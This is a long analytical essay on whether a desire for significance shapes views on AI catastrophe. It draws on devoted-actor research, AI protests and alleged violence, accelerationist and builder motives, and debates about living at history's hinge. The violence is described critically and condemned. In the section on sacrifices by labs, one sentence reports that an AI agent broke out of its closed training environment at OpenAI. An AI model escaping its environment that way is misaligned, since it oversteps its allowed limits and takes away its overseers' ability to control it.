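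Both sides may be right about different people. Someone who ignores every problem outside their job description would probably benefit from some of Harry's advice. But people who already lie awake thinking about extinction are more likely to need Karnofsky's, and also more likely to seek out essays about heroic responsibility.

### Keeping a role without much hope

The talk of dying with dignity that Valentine reported became common on LessWrong after Yudkowsky wrote, in a post dated 1 April 2022, that humanity was very unlikely to survive advanced AI. He proposed that people earn dignity by improving the odds of survival, however slightly, rather than giving up, and that they measure it by the logarithm of those odds.

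On a logarithmic scale, every doubling of the odds counts equally, so raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% earns about as much dignity as raising it from 10% to 18%. With eight billion people alive, the first improvement saves eight million lives on average and the second about 650 million.

This weakens the argument that purpose can't sustain the belief of people who have lost hope of preventing a catastrophe. With Yudkowsky's way of counting, they can still do work that they and their friends consider worthy.

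Yudkowsky also hoped this attitude would keep people honest. Someone who can only work if they expect to win may talk themselves into an implausible plan. If they can instead take pride in slightly improving terrible odds, they have less reason to exaggerate what they can do.

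## When does devotion to a cause lead to sacrifice or violence?

Yudkowsky's idea of dignity gives people a reason to keep working when they have little chance of success. The anthropologist Scott Atran and the psychologist Ángel Gómez study people who carry on against such odds at the risk of their lives, like soldiers facing a stronger army, and call them devoted actors. Devoted actors hold a value sacred and also feel at one with a group or cause, which psychologists call identity fusion. According to their model, people with both traits are the most willing to make great sacrifices, especially under threat. The psychologist William Swann, who developed the idea of identity fusion, later co-wrote some of the evidence against the model.

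### Refusing to trade a sacred value

A sacred value is one that its holder refuses to trade for money or other material goods. It can be secular, such as democracy or a homeland. In early laboratory experiments, mostly with American students, people often found ways to compromise on such values, so some psychologists called them "pseudosacred".

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, questioned people with much more at stake: 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Each person considered a hypothetical peace deal that required a painful concession. In one version for the settlers, Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank. A third of the settlers read only those terms. Another third read that the United States would also pay Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years. The rest read that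 the Palestinians would give up their own sacred claim, the right of refugees to return.

Some participants opposed the concession but didn't rule it out under all circumstances. They objected less when the deal included money or another practical benefit, as an economist would expect. Others, including 46% of the settlers, said no benefit to their people could justify it. Adding a benefit made these absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition.

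A symbolic concession by the other side had the opposite effect. Among absolutist settlers, it cut the odds of intense support for violence by three quarters, even though it didn't make people more confident that the deal would work. Presumably an offer of money offends absolutists because it implies the value has a price, while a concession shows that the enemy is giving up something sacred too.

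### Measuring identity fusion

Researchers often measure fusion by asking people to choose among pictures of two circles that overlap to different degrees. The small circle represents the person and the large one represents the group. Atran (2025) explains in *What Sustains Wars* that people who choose complete overlap think and behave differently from people who choose any other picture. In another version, people drag the small circle themselves and count as fused if they place it in the very centre of the large one.

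In a third method, people rate how strongly they agree with seven statements, such as "I am one with my position on gun control". As that example suggests, people can be fused with a cause as well as a group. An attack on either then feels to them like an attack on themselves.

### Fighters in Iraq and civilians in Spain

In early 2016, a team led by Gómez and Atran interviewed 56 fighters who had fought the Islamic State for the village of Kudilah in northern Iraq (*The devoted actor's will to fight*, 2017). The researchers asked the fighters which of five things they would do for a sacred value: die, let their family suffer, kill civilians, carry out a suicide attack, or torture women and children. The table shows how many of the five the fighters accepted on average.

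| Group | Fighters interviewed | Wounded in battle | Average number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peshmerga (Kurdish regional forces) | 19 | 63% | 2.56 |
| Kurds in the Iraqi army | 17 | 47% | 1.82 |
| Sunni Arab militia | 20 | 45% | 1.70 |

The fighters also had to choose between their most important values and the groups they were fused with. Fifty-nine percent put at least one value above their family, and these fighters accepted more of the five actions. In an online survey of 545 people in Spain, most chose their family, but the minority who chose the value were again more willing to make sacrifices for it, such as losing their job or going to jail.

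The more fighters thought their side surpassed the Islamic State in conviction, the more willing they were to make sacrifices. Their willingness was not reliably related to how they compared the two sides' manpower and weapons. Gomez (2023) reports a similar pattern in 31 studies with nearly 12,000 people in nine countries. Fusion was linked to a belief in the group's inner strength, which was linked to trust, which was linked to the will to fight.

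All 56 fighters counted as devoted actors, so the Iraqi study can't show how devoted actors differ from other people. Surveys of civilians allow that comparison. In the first, Sheikh (2016) and his co-authors interviewed 260 people in two Moroccan neighbourhoods and surveyed 644 Spaniards online. Atran reports that about a third of the Moroccans were devoted actors, who held strict Islamic law sacred and were fused with a close group of friends. Only these devoted actors were more willing than unwilling to make costly sacrifices. In a large Spanish sample, 12% were devoted actors for democracy, but only after a reminder of terrorism, and even they were more unwilling than willing to make such sacrifices.

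### Stated willingness and actual conduct

Most of this research records what people say they would do. The Spanish figure of 12% would amount to more than four million people if it held for all adults in Spain. Very few of them have ever had to give up anything for democracy, and we don't know how many would.

Gómez and Atran used battle wounds to check whether fighters' stated willingness to sacrifice matched their past behavior. Wounded fighters said they would sacrifice more, which suggests that it did. But being wounded may also strengthen a person's commitment, and who gets hit is partly luck. A better test comes from research on the 2011 Libyan civil war, which found that militiamen who were fused with their battalion were more likely to have volunteered for the front line than for supply work.

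Varmann and colleagues (2023) combined 90 studies of fusion with more than 35,000 participants. The average correlation between fusion and extreme support for a group was about 0.50, much higher than the 0.21 that Wood and Hales found between extremism and wanting things like respect. But the results varied greatly from study to study, and most of the outcomes were again measured with questionnaires about fighting, dying and sacrifice. The most common fusion questionnaire also asks whether people would do more for the group than other members would, so part of the correlation may come from overlap between the questions used to measure fusion and extreme support.

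The model's most distinctive claim is that fusion and sacred values have a greater effect together than the sum of their separate effects. In *Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice* (2021), Martel, Buhrmester and colleagues, including Swann and Gómez, tested this in six studies of people's positions on gun control and abortion. Fusion was consistently the best predictor of whether people said they would fight or die for the cause, but the researchers found no sign that it had more effect on people who also held their position sacred. They suggest that sacred values may matter more in conflicts between groups, which their surveys didn't emphasise. If so, the model applies better to wars than to ordinary political causes.

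### Is preventing AI catastrophe a sacred value?

None of these studies covered AI, and the usual test of a sacred value, whether someone refuses money to compromise it, works badly for extinction. A settler who gave up land could still enjoy the money, but nobody can spend money after everyone has died. Even a purely practical person who believed in the danger would therefore turn down a large bribe to ignore it.

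A more revealing test would be to offer a compromise that reduces the danger. Suppose a campaigner puts the chance of catastrophe at 40%. She can hold out for a complete ban on superhuman AI, which she thinks has a 10% chance of passing and would remove the risk. Or she can support a weaker law that is certain to pass and would cut the risk to 25%. Holding out leaves an average risk of 36%, so if she only wants to prevent catastrophe, she should support the weaker law. If she rejects it because she thinks allowing anyone to build such a system is a betrayal, she is treating the ban as sacred. But she might have a practical reason, such as a fear that the weaker law would make a later ban impossible. A researcher could check which reason applies by adding a large payment for safety research to the offer, as Ginges and colleagues added money to their peace deals, and seeing whether she became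 angrier.

Many people who worry about AI seem likely to accept such compromises. Rationalists and effective altruists routinely compare probabilities and benefits. Even Yudkowsky's idea of dignity depends on improving the odds of survival, and Holden Karnofsky works for one of the companies building the technology he worries about. People who think building superhuman AI is wrong in itself may be closer to the absolutists.

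Like significance-quest theory, this research is about commitment more than belief, so it is almost no evidence on whether a wish for purpose inflates estimates of the risk. It is more relevant to the persistence claim. Atran describes a study in which far-right partisans readily shared misinformation that touched on their sacred values and disregarded fact-checks. In Spanish prisons, convicted jihadists reported being as fused with their group and religion as when they were sentenced, on average more than four years earlier, while members of criminal gangs reported less fusion than before. According to *Willingness to sacrifice among convicted Islamist terrorists versus violent gang members*, the jihadists were also the only prisoners more willing to sacrifice for their value than for their group. If some people come to hold a position on AI sacred, they may be equally slow to accept reassuring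 evidence.

Atran also reports that when people felt socially excluded, values that had been important to them became sacred, and they grew more willing to make sacrifices. Mocking people as members of a doomsday cult could therefore make some of them less open to compromise.

### Hunger strikes, blockades and the Zizians

People worried about AI have made sacrifices for the cause, nearly all of them peaceful. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi did the same outside Google DeepMind's office in London. Members of the protest group Stop AI blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco that year, and police arrested several of them.

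A hunger striker gives up comfort and perhaps health without making anyone else suffer. Trazzi's demand was also modest. He wanted DeepMind to say that it would stop releasing more powerful models if the other leading companies agreed to do the same. He was prepared to suffer for the cause but left room for negotiation, so willingness to sacrifice isn't enough to show that someone is an absolutist.

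The Zizians are the most violent group with roots among the rationalists. AP's *Competency review ordered for leader of cultlike Zizians group* (2026) reports that a judge ordered a mental competency evaluation for their leader, Jack LaSota, known as Ziz, while she was awaiting trial on a federal gun charge. Investigators link the group to the deaths of six people: a landlord in California, the parents of one of its associates, a US Border Patrol agent, and two people from the group's circle.

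The Zizians worried about AI, but they also had extreme views on animal rights and their own theories of the mind and of how to respond to threats. None of the six deaths came from an attack on an AI company. The interviews in Asterisk, which described members' sense of their own importance, are better evidence for a link between violence and grandiosity than for one between violence and fear of AI. Like the devoted actors in Atran's studies, the Zizians had intense ties to each other and principles they wouldn't compromise on. But nobody measured their fusion with the group before the deaths, and it's easy to find devotion in people once we know they are accused of violence.

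### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The attack of April 2026 had a much clearer connection to AI. According to Courthouse News, federal prosecutors accuse a 20-year-old Texas man of travelling to San Francisco to kill Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They say he threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home early on 10 April and started a fire. They also allege that he threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and kill the people inside, had written about his opposition to AI companies, and carried a list of AI executives' names and addresses.

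On 5 May he pleaded not guilty in a state court to attempted murder and attempted arson (Newsday, 2026). In June, police were looking into whether he had help (Maxwell, 2026). In July, a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026). His lawyer said that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was now receiving treatment. He had not been convicted of anything by then.

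AI safety groups condemned the attack. According to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, said that "violence and intimidation of any kind" had no place in the debate. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, said that the accused man had no role in the group. He had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. According to PauseAI, none explicitly called for violence, although one was flagged as "ambiguous".

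### Does talk of extinction license violence?

Some critics blame the attack on apocalyptic rhetoric. They argue that if people hear often enough that a few companies are about to kill everyone, someone will eventually decide that violence is self-defence. The concern is reasonable. Most extremists want something that other people don't value, such as a caliphate, but nearly everyone wants to prevent human extinction. A person who thinks only in terms of expected benefits may feel that ordinary moral rules no longer apply when eight billion lives are at stake.

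To see violence as justified, someone who believes in the danger from AI has to think that attacking one person would make everyone safer, even though other people and companies would continue the same work and the attack would discredit peaceful campaigners. They also have to give up the rule against harming people in the service of a theory. Warnings about extinction don't imply either of these things, and the groups that issue the warnings publicly reject violence.

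Anti-technology violence is older than the current fear of AI. Ted Kaczynski, an American mathematician whose bombs killed three people between 1978 and 1995, wanted to bring down industrial society because he thought it destroyed human freedom. Mauro Lubrano, who studies terrorism at the University of Bath, traces anti-technology extremism to several movements, including anarchists who see technology as a tool of domination, eco-extremists who want to avenge wild nature, and eco-fascists. An attacker might also hate AI companies because of lost jobs, surveillance or the wealth of their owners. To show that fear of extinction caused an attack, an investigator would have to rule out these other motives.

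A handful of cases can't show that believers are unusually violent. The United States has roughly five homicides a year per 100,000 people. If 100,000 Americans took AI catastrophe seriously and were as violent as everyone else, we would expect them to commit about five killings a year for reasons unconnected with AI. Nobody knows how many believers there are, and journalists single out the violent ones and ignore the rest.

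This comparison offers little evidence about whom a violent person chooses to attack. Someone in the middle of a psychotic episode might have become violent whatever he had read, but his reading could still have led him to one house rather than another. So the rhetoric may affect who is attacked even if it doesn't increase the total amount of violence. People who warn about AI therefore have good reason to state plainly that violence is wrong and would not help, and to watch for members of their groups who are becoming isolated or desperate. Martel and colleagues suggest that giving such people something constructive to believe in may be easier than talking them out of believing.

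None of this affects the probability of catastrophe. If a man burned down a coal-fired power station because he feared climate change, the planet would keep warming at the same rate, and scientists would still measure it with thermometers. The same applies to admirable sacrifices. Trazzi's hunger strike showed that he was sincere, but we would still have to study AI systems to learn whether he was right.

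## Do the people building powerful AI find the same significance in it?

While Trazzi fasted outside Google DeepMind's office, the people inside were developing a technology that many in the industry consider the most important ever invented. If wanting to matter can make people overestimate the danger of AI, it could also distort the judgement of those who build AI or want it sooner.

### Something closer to a religion

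Sam Altman made his best-known remark on the subject in 2013, two years before OpenAI was founded. In a short blog post, *Successful people*, he repeated a saying he had heard from the technology executive Qi Lu, which ends "The most successful people create religions." He added that the most successful founders want to create "something closer to a religion" and find that forming a company is the easiest way to do it.

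The journalist Karen Hao used the remark as an epigraph for *Empire of AI*, her 2025 book about OpenAI. People tend to make it stronger when they repeat it. In an interview quoted in *Karen Hao on Sam Altman*, Hao herself describes Altman as saying that founders "set off to build a religion". The original post doesn't mention AI. Altman was explaining why big companies rarely begin with a change of plan, so the post is better evidence that he understood the power of a mission than that he considered his own sacred.

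Just Go Grind, a newsletter about start-ups, quotes Sam Altman as wanting each new project to "make the rest of my career look like a footnote". He has also written, in a passage quoted in *Sam Altman // Success*, that people usually start out wanting a huge amount of money and end up wanting to create something important. If he is right, many founders develop their sense of purpose after they start building, as the side-effect claim would suggest.

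Hao and Charlie Warzel also reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led employees in chants of "Feel the AGI!" At a leadership retreat, he burned a wooden effigy of an AI that didn't share human aims, to symbolise OpenAI's commitment to its founding principles. Journalists are more likely to report events like this than routine technical work, but the story suggests that some staff shared a narrative about their work as well as a technical plan.

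According to Calf Kicker's *Before OpenAI, Sam Altman Argued the Most Powerful Companies Function Like Religions*, Hao thinks Altman used a mission of this kind to attract talent and public goodwill because he couldn't compete with Google on money. This supports the selection claim for the employees, since a mission appeals most to people who want one. It is weaker evidence about Altman, who could have had commercial reasons for offering other people a purpose.

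### Accelerationists

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement to speed up technological progress, including AI. Someone posting as Beff Jezos announced it on Twitter in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and early critic, complained of the movement's "god complex". She places accelerationists and people worried about extinction in the same family of ideologies.

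*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a founding text from July 2022, argues from physics that the universe favours matter that captures energy and uses it up, and describes life, intelligence and capitalism as increasingly effective ways of doing so. Accelerationists therefore aim to follow the "will of the universe" and speak of "having faith" in the process. Some, including Beff Jezos, expect intelligence to move into non-biological forms in order to spread to the stars.

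One reader replied with a story about a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because it is the will of the universe that her nutrients return to the soil. This is a good objection, because a future can be likely without being desirable.

The physics also doesn't fit a heroic role very well. If the universe favours smarter civilisations anyway, it is hard to see why those civilisations need anyone's help. Accelerationists matter more if somebody could hold progress back, and the founding text does argue against regulators and "AGI alarmists".

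In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) puts Beff Jezos first in a list of "patron saints" and describes technologists as heroes who undertake "the Hero's Journey", conquer dragons, and are "not victims" but "conquerors". He says their enemies are bad ideas, including "existential risk". He also writes that building something new is more fulfilling than wealth or fame. His view of the future is more modest. He rejects both utopia and apocalypse and thinks change happens only at the margin.

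Andreessen defends markets on moral grounds, arguing that they divert people who would otherwise "raise armies and start religions". Altman thought the best founders wanted something like a religion and ended up with a company. Both descriptions fit Kruglanski's idea that people can satisfy the same need in very different ways.

The manifesto's strongest moral claim is that slowing AI down leads to deaths that AI could have prevented, and that these deaths are "a form of murder". Suppose AI would eventually prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths each year. A year's delay would then lead to six million deaths. But if that year reduced the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it would save 80 million of the eight billion people alive, on average. On these figures, delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than 0.075 percentage points. Andreessen's conclusion therefore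 depends on the risk being tiny or on delay doing almost nothing to reduce it, and someone who enjoys the role of conqueror has a reason to accept either assumption too easily.

### Thiel's lectures on the Antichrist

Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, has described people who warn about AI in biblical terms. In September and October 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the deceiver whose rise marks the start of the end times in Christian tradition.

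Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) quotes Thiel as saying that in this century "the Antichrist is a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He described Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as the Antichrist's "legionnaires". He argues that people frightened by talk of catastrophe will accept a world government that promises "peace and safety", which would then become a tyranny. A secular person could share that political worry, but Thiel's theology turns it into a struggle over the fate of the world.

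In Thiel's account of that struggle, a force called the katechon holds the Antichrist back. He thought the United States was the natural candidate for both katechon and Antichrist. He gave his listeners no formula for resisting and told them to make their own choices. But he also told his hosts, who promote Christianity in the technology industry, that their work in San Francisco might matter more than all other Christian work in the world combined, according to transcripts quoted in The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.’* This offered them a very important role, and Farrow's *Corrupting the Katechon*, a theological critique of Thiel's later writing, calls the figure who fills it "The Tech Bro as Katechon".

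An essay on the Antichrist from Word on Fire, a Catholic organisation, describes Pierre in *War and Peace*, who becomes convinced that the Book of Revelation involves him personally. He doesn't know how, but he revels in the connection.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, observes that Thiel's Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate his investments. Lichtenberg doesn't conclude that Thiel is insincere, since Thiel has studied these questions for a long time. Arc Magazine reports that Thiel also named Andreessen, a fellow investor and an opponent of AI regulation, as a lesser antichrist, which self-interest doesn't explain.

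### How the motive would bias a builder

A developer's work is most significant if AI will transform the world, it can go well, and it matters who builds it. For a laboratory that considers itself more careful than its closest rival, the table gives three possible views of the chance of catastrophe if someone builds AI powerful enough to cause one.

| View | Chance if the careful lab is first | Chance if its rival is first | Difference the lab can make |
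|---|---|---|---|
| AI is safe whoever builds it | 5% | 5% | 0 points |
| AI is deadly whoever builds it | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| Care makes AI much safer | 20% | 50% | 30 points |

If there is only a one in ten chance that anyone will build such a system soon, the 30 points shrink to three. So a wish for purpose should make the lab's employees expect very powerful AI and favour the third view. It gives them a reason to believe that the danger is smaller if their lab builds the system, but not to deny the danger.

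Altman's public statements fit this pattern. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) predicts that what people can do with AI will "dwarf" what they could do with steam engines or electricity, and that most people could live more meaningful lives. He adds that this outcome is "not guaranteed". But someone who reached these views by careful reasoning could have written the same thing.

### People who build AI because they fear it

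Fear of catastrophe has led some people to start AI companies. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), such fears motivated the creation of OpenAI in 2015. Its founders trusted a nonprofit more than Google to build artificial general intelligence. Some OpenAI staff later left over similar concerns and founded Anthropic in 2021.

The builders' role depends on the danger being real and on their own ability to avert it. A protester who wants everyone to stop needs only to believe the danger is real and have some hope of persuading people. Builders must also believe that the good from their extra care outweighs the harm from the extra competition.

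People who hold this position will find it hard to refute. Evidence suggesting that AI is more dangerous makes careful builders seem more necessary, and evidence suggesting that it is safer gives them less reason to stop. Only evidence that their care makes little difference would count clearly against building, and accepting that conclusion would take away the most significance from their work. If the purpose motive affects these people, we should therefore look for evidence of the persistence claim in their confidence in their own methods, not in their estimates of the danger.

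In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for asserting, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their jobs. Mowshowitz calls this the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment". The theory is flattering to people who are good at their jobs, but it may still be correct, as it largely is in aviation.

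A researcher could ask employees at several labs to fill in the table's percentages. If the staff of every lab rated their own as the safest, most of them would have to be wrong. That alone wouldn't show that purpose had biased them, because people may join the lab they already trust most. A better test would be to ask the same people again after they had moved to a rival for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a spouse's new job, and see whether their estimates had shifted in the new employer's favor.

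### Money, curiosity, competition and argument

Money is the most obvious rival explanation. Mother Jones notes that Andreessen's firm has invested in dozens of AI companies, and a critic in The Conversation thinks his manifesto would leave people like him free to profit without interference. Investors have good reason to dislike regulation whether or not they see themselves as heroes. But money explains OpenAI's beginnings less well. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* opposes the company's plan to weaken its nonprofit control. It quotes Altman saying in 2017 that OpenAI was a nonprofit so that it would never make decisions to benefit shareholders. The campaigners quoted him because they thought he was abandoning that principle, so his motives may have changed along with the amount of money involved.

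Some researchers build AI out of curiosity. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks made modern AI possible, told The New Yorker in 2015 that he could give the usual arguments for continuing his research, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He already feared how governments would use the technology. Curiosity can keep someone building AI without biasing their view of whether the result will be good.

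In a 2017 survey of 45 projects aiming at artificial general intelligence, Seth Baum found that their stated goals were mostly to benefit humanity or advance knowledge. These goals are consistent with a mixture of purpose and curiosity, but organisations rarely say publicly that they want to make money. Stated goals also don't show why any particular engineer took the job.

Competition could keep people building even if none of them wanted glory. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down in September 2026, and that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin still thought the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. A lab that stops alone may lose its customers and staff while the technology advances at nearly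 the same rate.

Some people build AI because they find the arguments for it convincing. The founding text of e/acc argues that regulators work with simple models of a society too complex to predict, and that a mistake at the top of a hierarchy spreads to everything below it. That argument doesn't depend on e/acc's claims about the will of the universe. Someone who has watched a relative die of an incurable disease can also want faster medical research without wanting to be a hero.

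### The proposal to limit superintelligence

Developers have also said things that someone who wanted to be the hero might be reluctant to say. The open letter quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to success first. In a later blog post, Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to be a voice, "but not to have all the power".

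On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman went further and proposed that labs agree on limits to how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may exceed people, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a lab would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. They also conceded that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

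This counts against a simple version of the motive, in which builders convince themselves that all will be well if they are in charge. But OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, leaves them in charge for now. There, Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. And because the limits would apply to every lab, OpenAI wouldn't have to give up its place among the leaders.

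Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence. In September, an AI agent broke out of the closed environment in which OpenAI was training it. OpenAI temporarily halted work on its strongest models in response, which it says came at "a real competitive cost", as Constantin reports. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that on the day of the proposal, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Both companies accepted delays, which suggests that the desire to be first doesn't override everything else, but neither gave up its role as a builder. The strongest evidence against the motive would be a leading lab keeping a promise like the one in OpenAI's charter and handing the work to a safer rival.

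### Purpose on both sides

Builders and campaigners both matter more if AI will transform the world, so they share an interest in believing that it will. If both exaggerate how much AI will change, their disagreement about safety can't correct the error. But other people can check the belief against what AI systems do. In November 2026, for example, AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and the proof was valid whatever the AI's developers hoped to be remembered for.

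The wish for purpose doesn't help settle the questions on which they disagree, such as whether slowing AI down now would reduce the chance of catastrophe. Some people find meaning in working for a slowdown, and others find it in building as fast as they can. If finding purpose in an answer proved the answer wrong, both sides would be wrong, which is impossible because a slowdown either would reduce the chance of catastrophe or wouldn't.

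## Why do so many generations believe they live at history's turning point?

People who build AI and people who campaign against it may both believe that the next few years will decide humanity's future. People have believed something similar about their own time for more than two thousand years. In the third century BC, the statesman Li Si urged the king of Qin to conquer the rival Chinese states, saying that this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2020) quotes Li Si as an example of how easily people overrate the present.

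*The Sense of an Ending*, by the literary critic Frank Kermode (1967), gives many more examples. The twelfth-century abbot Joachim of Flora divided history into three ages and calculated from the Bible that the last transition would begin in 1260. When a new star appeared in Cassiopeia in 1572, English people who thought they were living "in the dregs of time" took it as confirmation that God's judgement was near.

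Temporal exceptionalism, the belief that one's own time matters far more than others, is sometimes correct. Qin did unify China in 221 BC, so Li Si was right that his king had a rare opportunity, even if he exaggerated how rare. But if people generally overrate their own era, those who work on AI probably do too. That would support the inflation claim only if they overrate it because they want a sense of purpose.

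### Living in the middle of the story

Readers learn from a story's ending what the earlier events meant. Kermode points out that nobody sees history this way, because people are born long after it began and die before it ends. He thinks they make sense of their lives by imagining a beginning and an end that fit together. The end they imagine stands partly for their own deaths. People also tend to assume that their own time has an extraordinary relation to the future.

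Kermode found the belief that one's own time is a turning point even in scholars who should have known better. The sociologist Pitirim Sorokin compared crises in many societies and still concluded that the twentieth century was going through the greatest of them. The ends of centuries and millennia also encourage the belief. Emperor Otto III had scenes from the Apocalypse on his coronation robe around the year 1000, and Europeans talked of decadence and renewal as the nineteenth century ended. Predicted dates for the end of the world repeatedly passed without incident, but people could still feel that they lived between two ages.

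Kermode's explanation for temporal exceptionalism is the closest to the purpose motive. He thinks people place themselves near the end because they need their lives to mean something. But he was interpreting literature, and he chose his examples from people who had written about a crisis. Those who thought their century was ordinary had less reason to write about it. He also describes sceptics, such as the monk Adso, who argued in 954 that nobody could predict the end. So we know that some people in many generations believed they lived at a turning point, but we don't know how common the belief was.

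Kermode called crisis "a way of thinking about one's moment" and doubted that nuclear bombs gave people more authentic feelings of crisis than visions of armies in the sky had given their ancestors. He may be right about the feelings, but the bombs, unlike the visions, could kill people. Kermode also accepted that technology was changing faster than ever.

### Chronocentrism

The writer Tom Standage uses "chronocentrism" for the egotism of thinking that one's own generation is "poised on the very cusp of history". The economist Bellemare (2013) quotes this definition on his blog and treats chronocentrism as a cognitive bias. He links it to experiments on the "end of history illusion", in which people expected their own personalities and tastes to change less in the future than they had in the past. But psychologists don't seem to have tested directly whether people overrate the importance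 of their own era.

The nearest evidence is about single events. In *Predicting history* (2019), Risi, Sharma and three colleagues studied 1,952,029 US State Department cables from 1973 to 1979. They scored each cable on how important its author seemed to think it was, using signs such as its secrecy level and whether it was meant for senior officials. They then checked which cables government historians chose decades later for the official record of American foreign policy. The historians chose only 1,723, or 0.09%.

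The highest-scoring cables were about four percentage points more likely to be in the official record than the lowest-scoring ones. That gap is roughly 45 times the average rate, so officials had some sense of what would matter. But most of the cables they treated as important were soon of little interest. In one test, the researchers used the scores to pick out historic cables and were right 17 times and wrong 753 times. Matthew Connelly, the historian on the team, told Scientific American that he sees "a kind of narcissism of the present". His phrase goes a little beyond the data, because an official who marks a cable as important wants someone to read it soon and may not care what historians will think.

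Memory may also make the present look special. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggests that societies give equal space in memory to longer and longer periods as they look further back. The period from two to four lifetimes ago, for example, would get about as much space as the period from one to two lifetimes ago. Important events would then seem to come faster towards the present, whichever century the person listing them lived in.

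*Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replies that the greatest milestones of the last 700,000 years are likely to keep their importance. That is plausible for fire or farming, but the paper's examples of milestones that people recognised at once include the internet and AI, which are too recent to show whether their importance will last.

Faulty memory and the vividness of current events can lead people to overrate the present even if they have no wish for purpose or heroism. Chronocentrism alone is therefore weak evidence of motivated reasoning.

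### Parfit's claim and MacAskill's doubts

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in 2011 that "We live during the hinge of history." He thought technology would soon let people transform themselves and their descendants. If humanity acted wisely for a few centuries, it would survive its most dangerous period and could spread to other planets. In a 2015 talk he added that there may be no other intelligent life in the observable universe. A civilisation that could fill the galaxy for billions of years might therefore depend on us.

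Parfit mostly asserted this without argument, so MacAskill tried to work out whether it was true. He identified two views that would support it. One is that the risk of extinction is unusually high now but will fall later, and that people can do a lot to reduce it. The other is that someone will soon invent a technology, most likely superhuman AI, that lets whoever controls it lock in their values for the rest of history. Both views give people alive today a very important role.

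MacAskill measures the influence of a time by how much good a person could expect to do by spending a given amount of resources then, rather than investing them for later. He asks how likely we are to be among the million most influential people who will ever live, if civilisation has a vast future. He says that before looking at any evidence, each of us should reason as if we were picked at random from everyone who ever lives. If 100 trillion people are still to come, the chance of being in the top million is one in 100 million.

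Good evidence could raise that figure. A likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence by how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Going from one in 100 million to one in ten would require a ratio of about 10 million. MacAskill notes that a clinical trial that only just reaches statistical significance provides a ratio of about 3, and that statisticians regard 100 as decisive. He doubts that informal arguments about future technology can provide evidence so much stronger than this.

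MacAskill also argues that anyone who seems to be among the most influential people ever should suspect a mistake in their reasoning, just as we would suspect that a pack of cards dealt in perfect order had not been shuffled. He admits that people like him, who want the world to do more to prevent extinction, may unconsciously overstate the case. This is a form of motivated reasoning, but the motive he describes is a wish to persuade others rather than a wish to matter.

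### Two ways to calculate the starting probability

In *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* (2022), Andreas Mogensen replies that MacAskill changed the question. Parfit thought our time was decisive because humanity might not survive it, but MacAskill's version assumes that a vast number of people will live after us. If we knew MacAskill's version was true, we would have no urgent need to prevent extinction.

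This can be fixed by allowing for uncertainty about how long civilisation will last, but the starting probability then changes a great deal. Suppose there is a 20% chance that civilisation lasts 100 centuries in all, and an 80% chance that it lasts 10 million. The expected number of centuries is

0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10,000,000 ≈ 8 million.

It is tempting to conclude that our century has a 1 in 8 million chance of being the most influential. But in the short history the chance is 1 in 100, and in the long one it is 1 in 10 million. We should average those two chances, weighting each by how likely that history is:

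0.2 × 1/100 + 0.8 × 1/10,000,000 ≈ 0.002, or 1 in 500.

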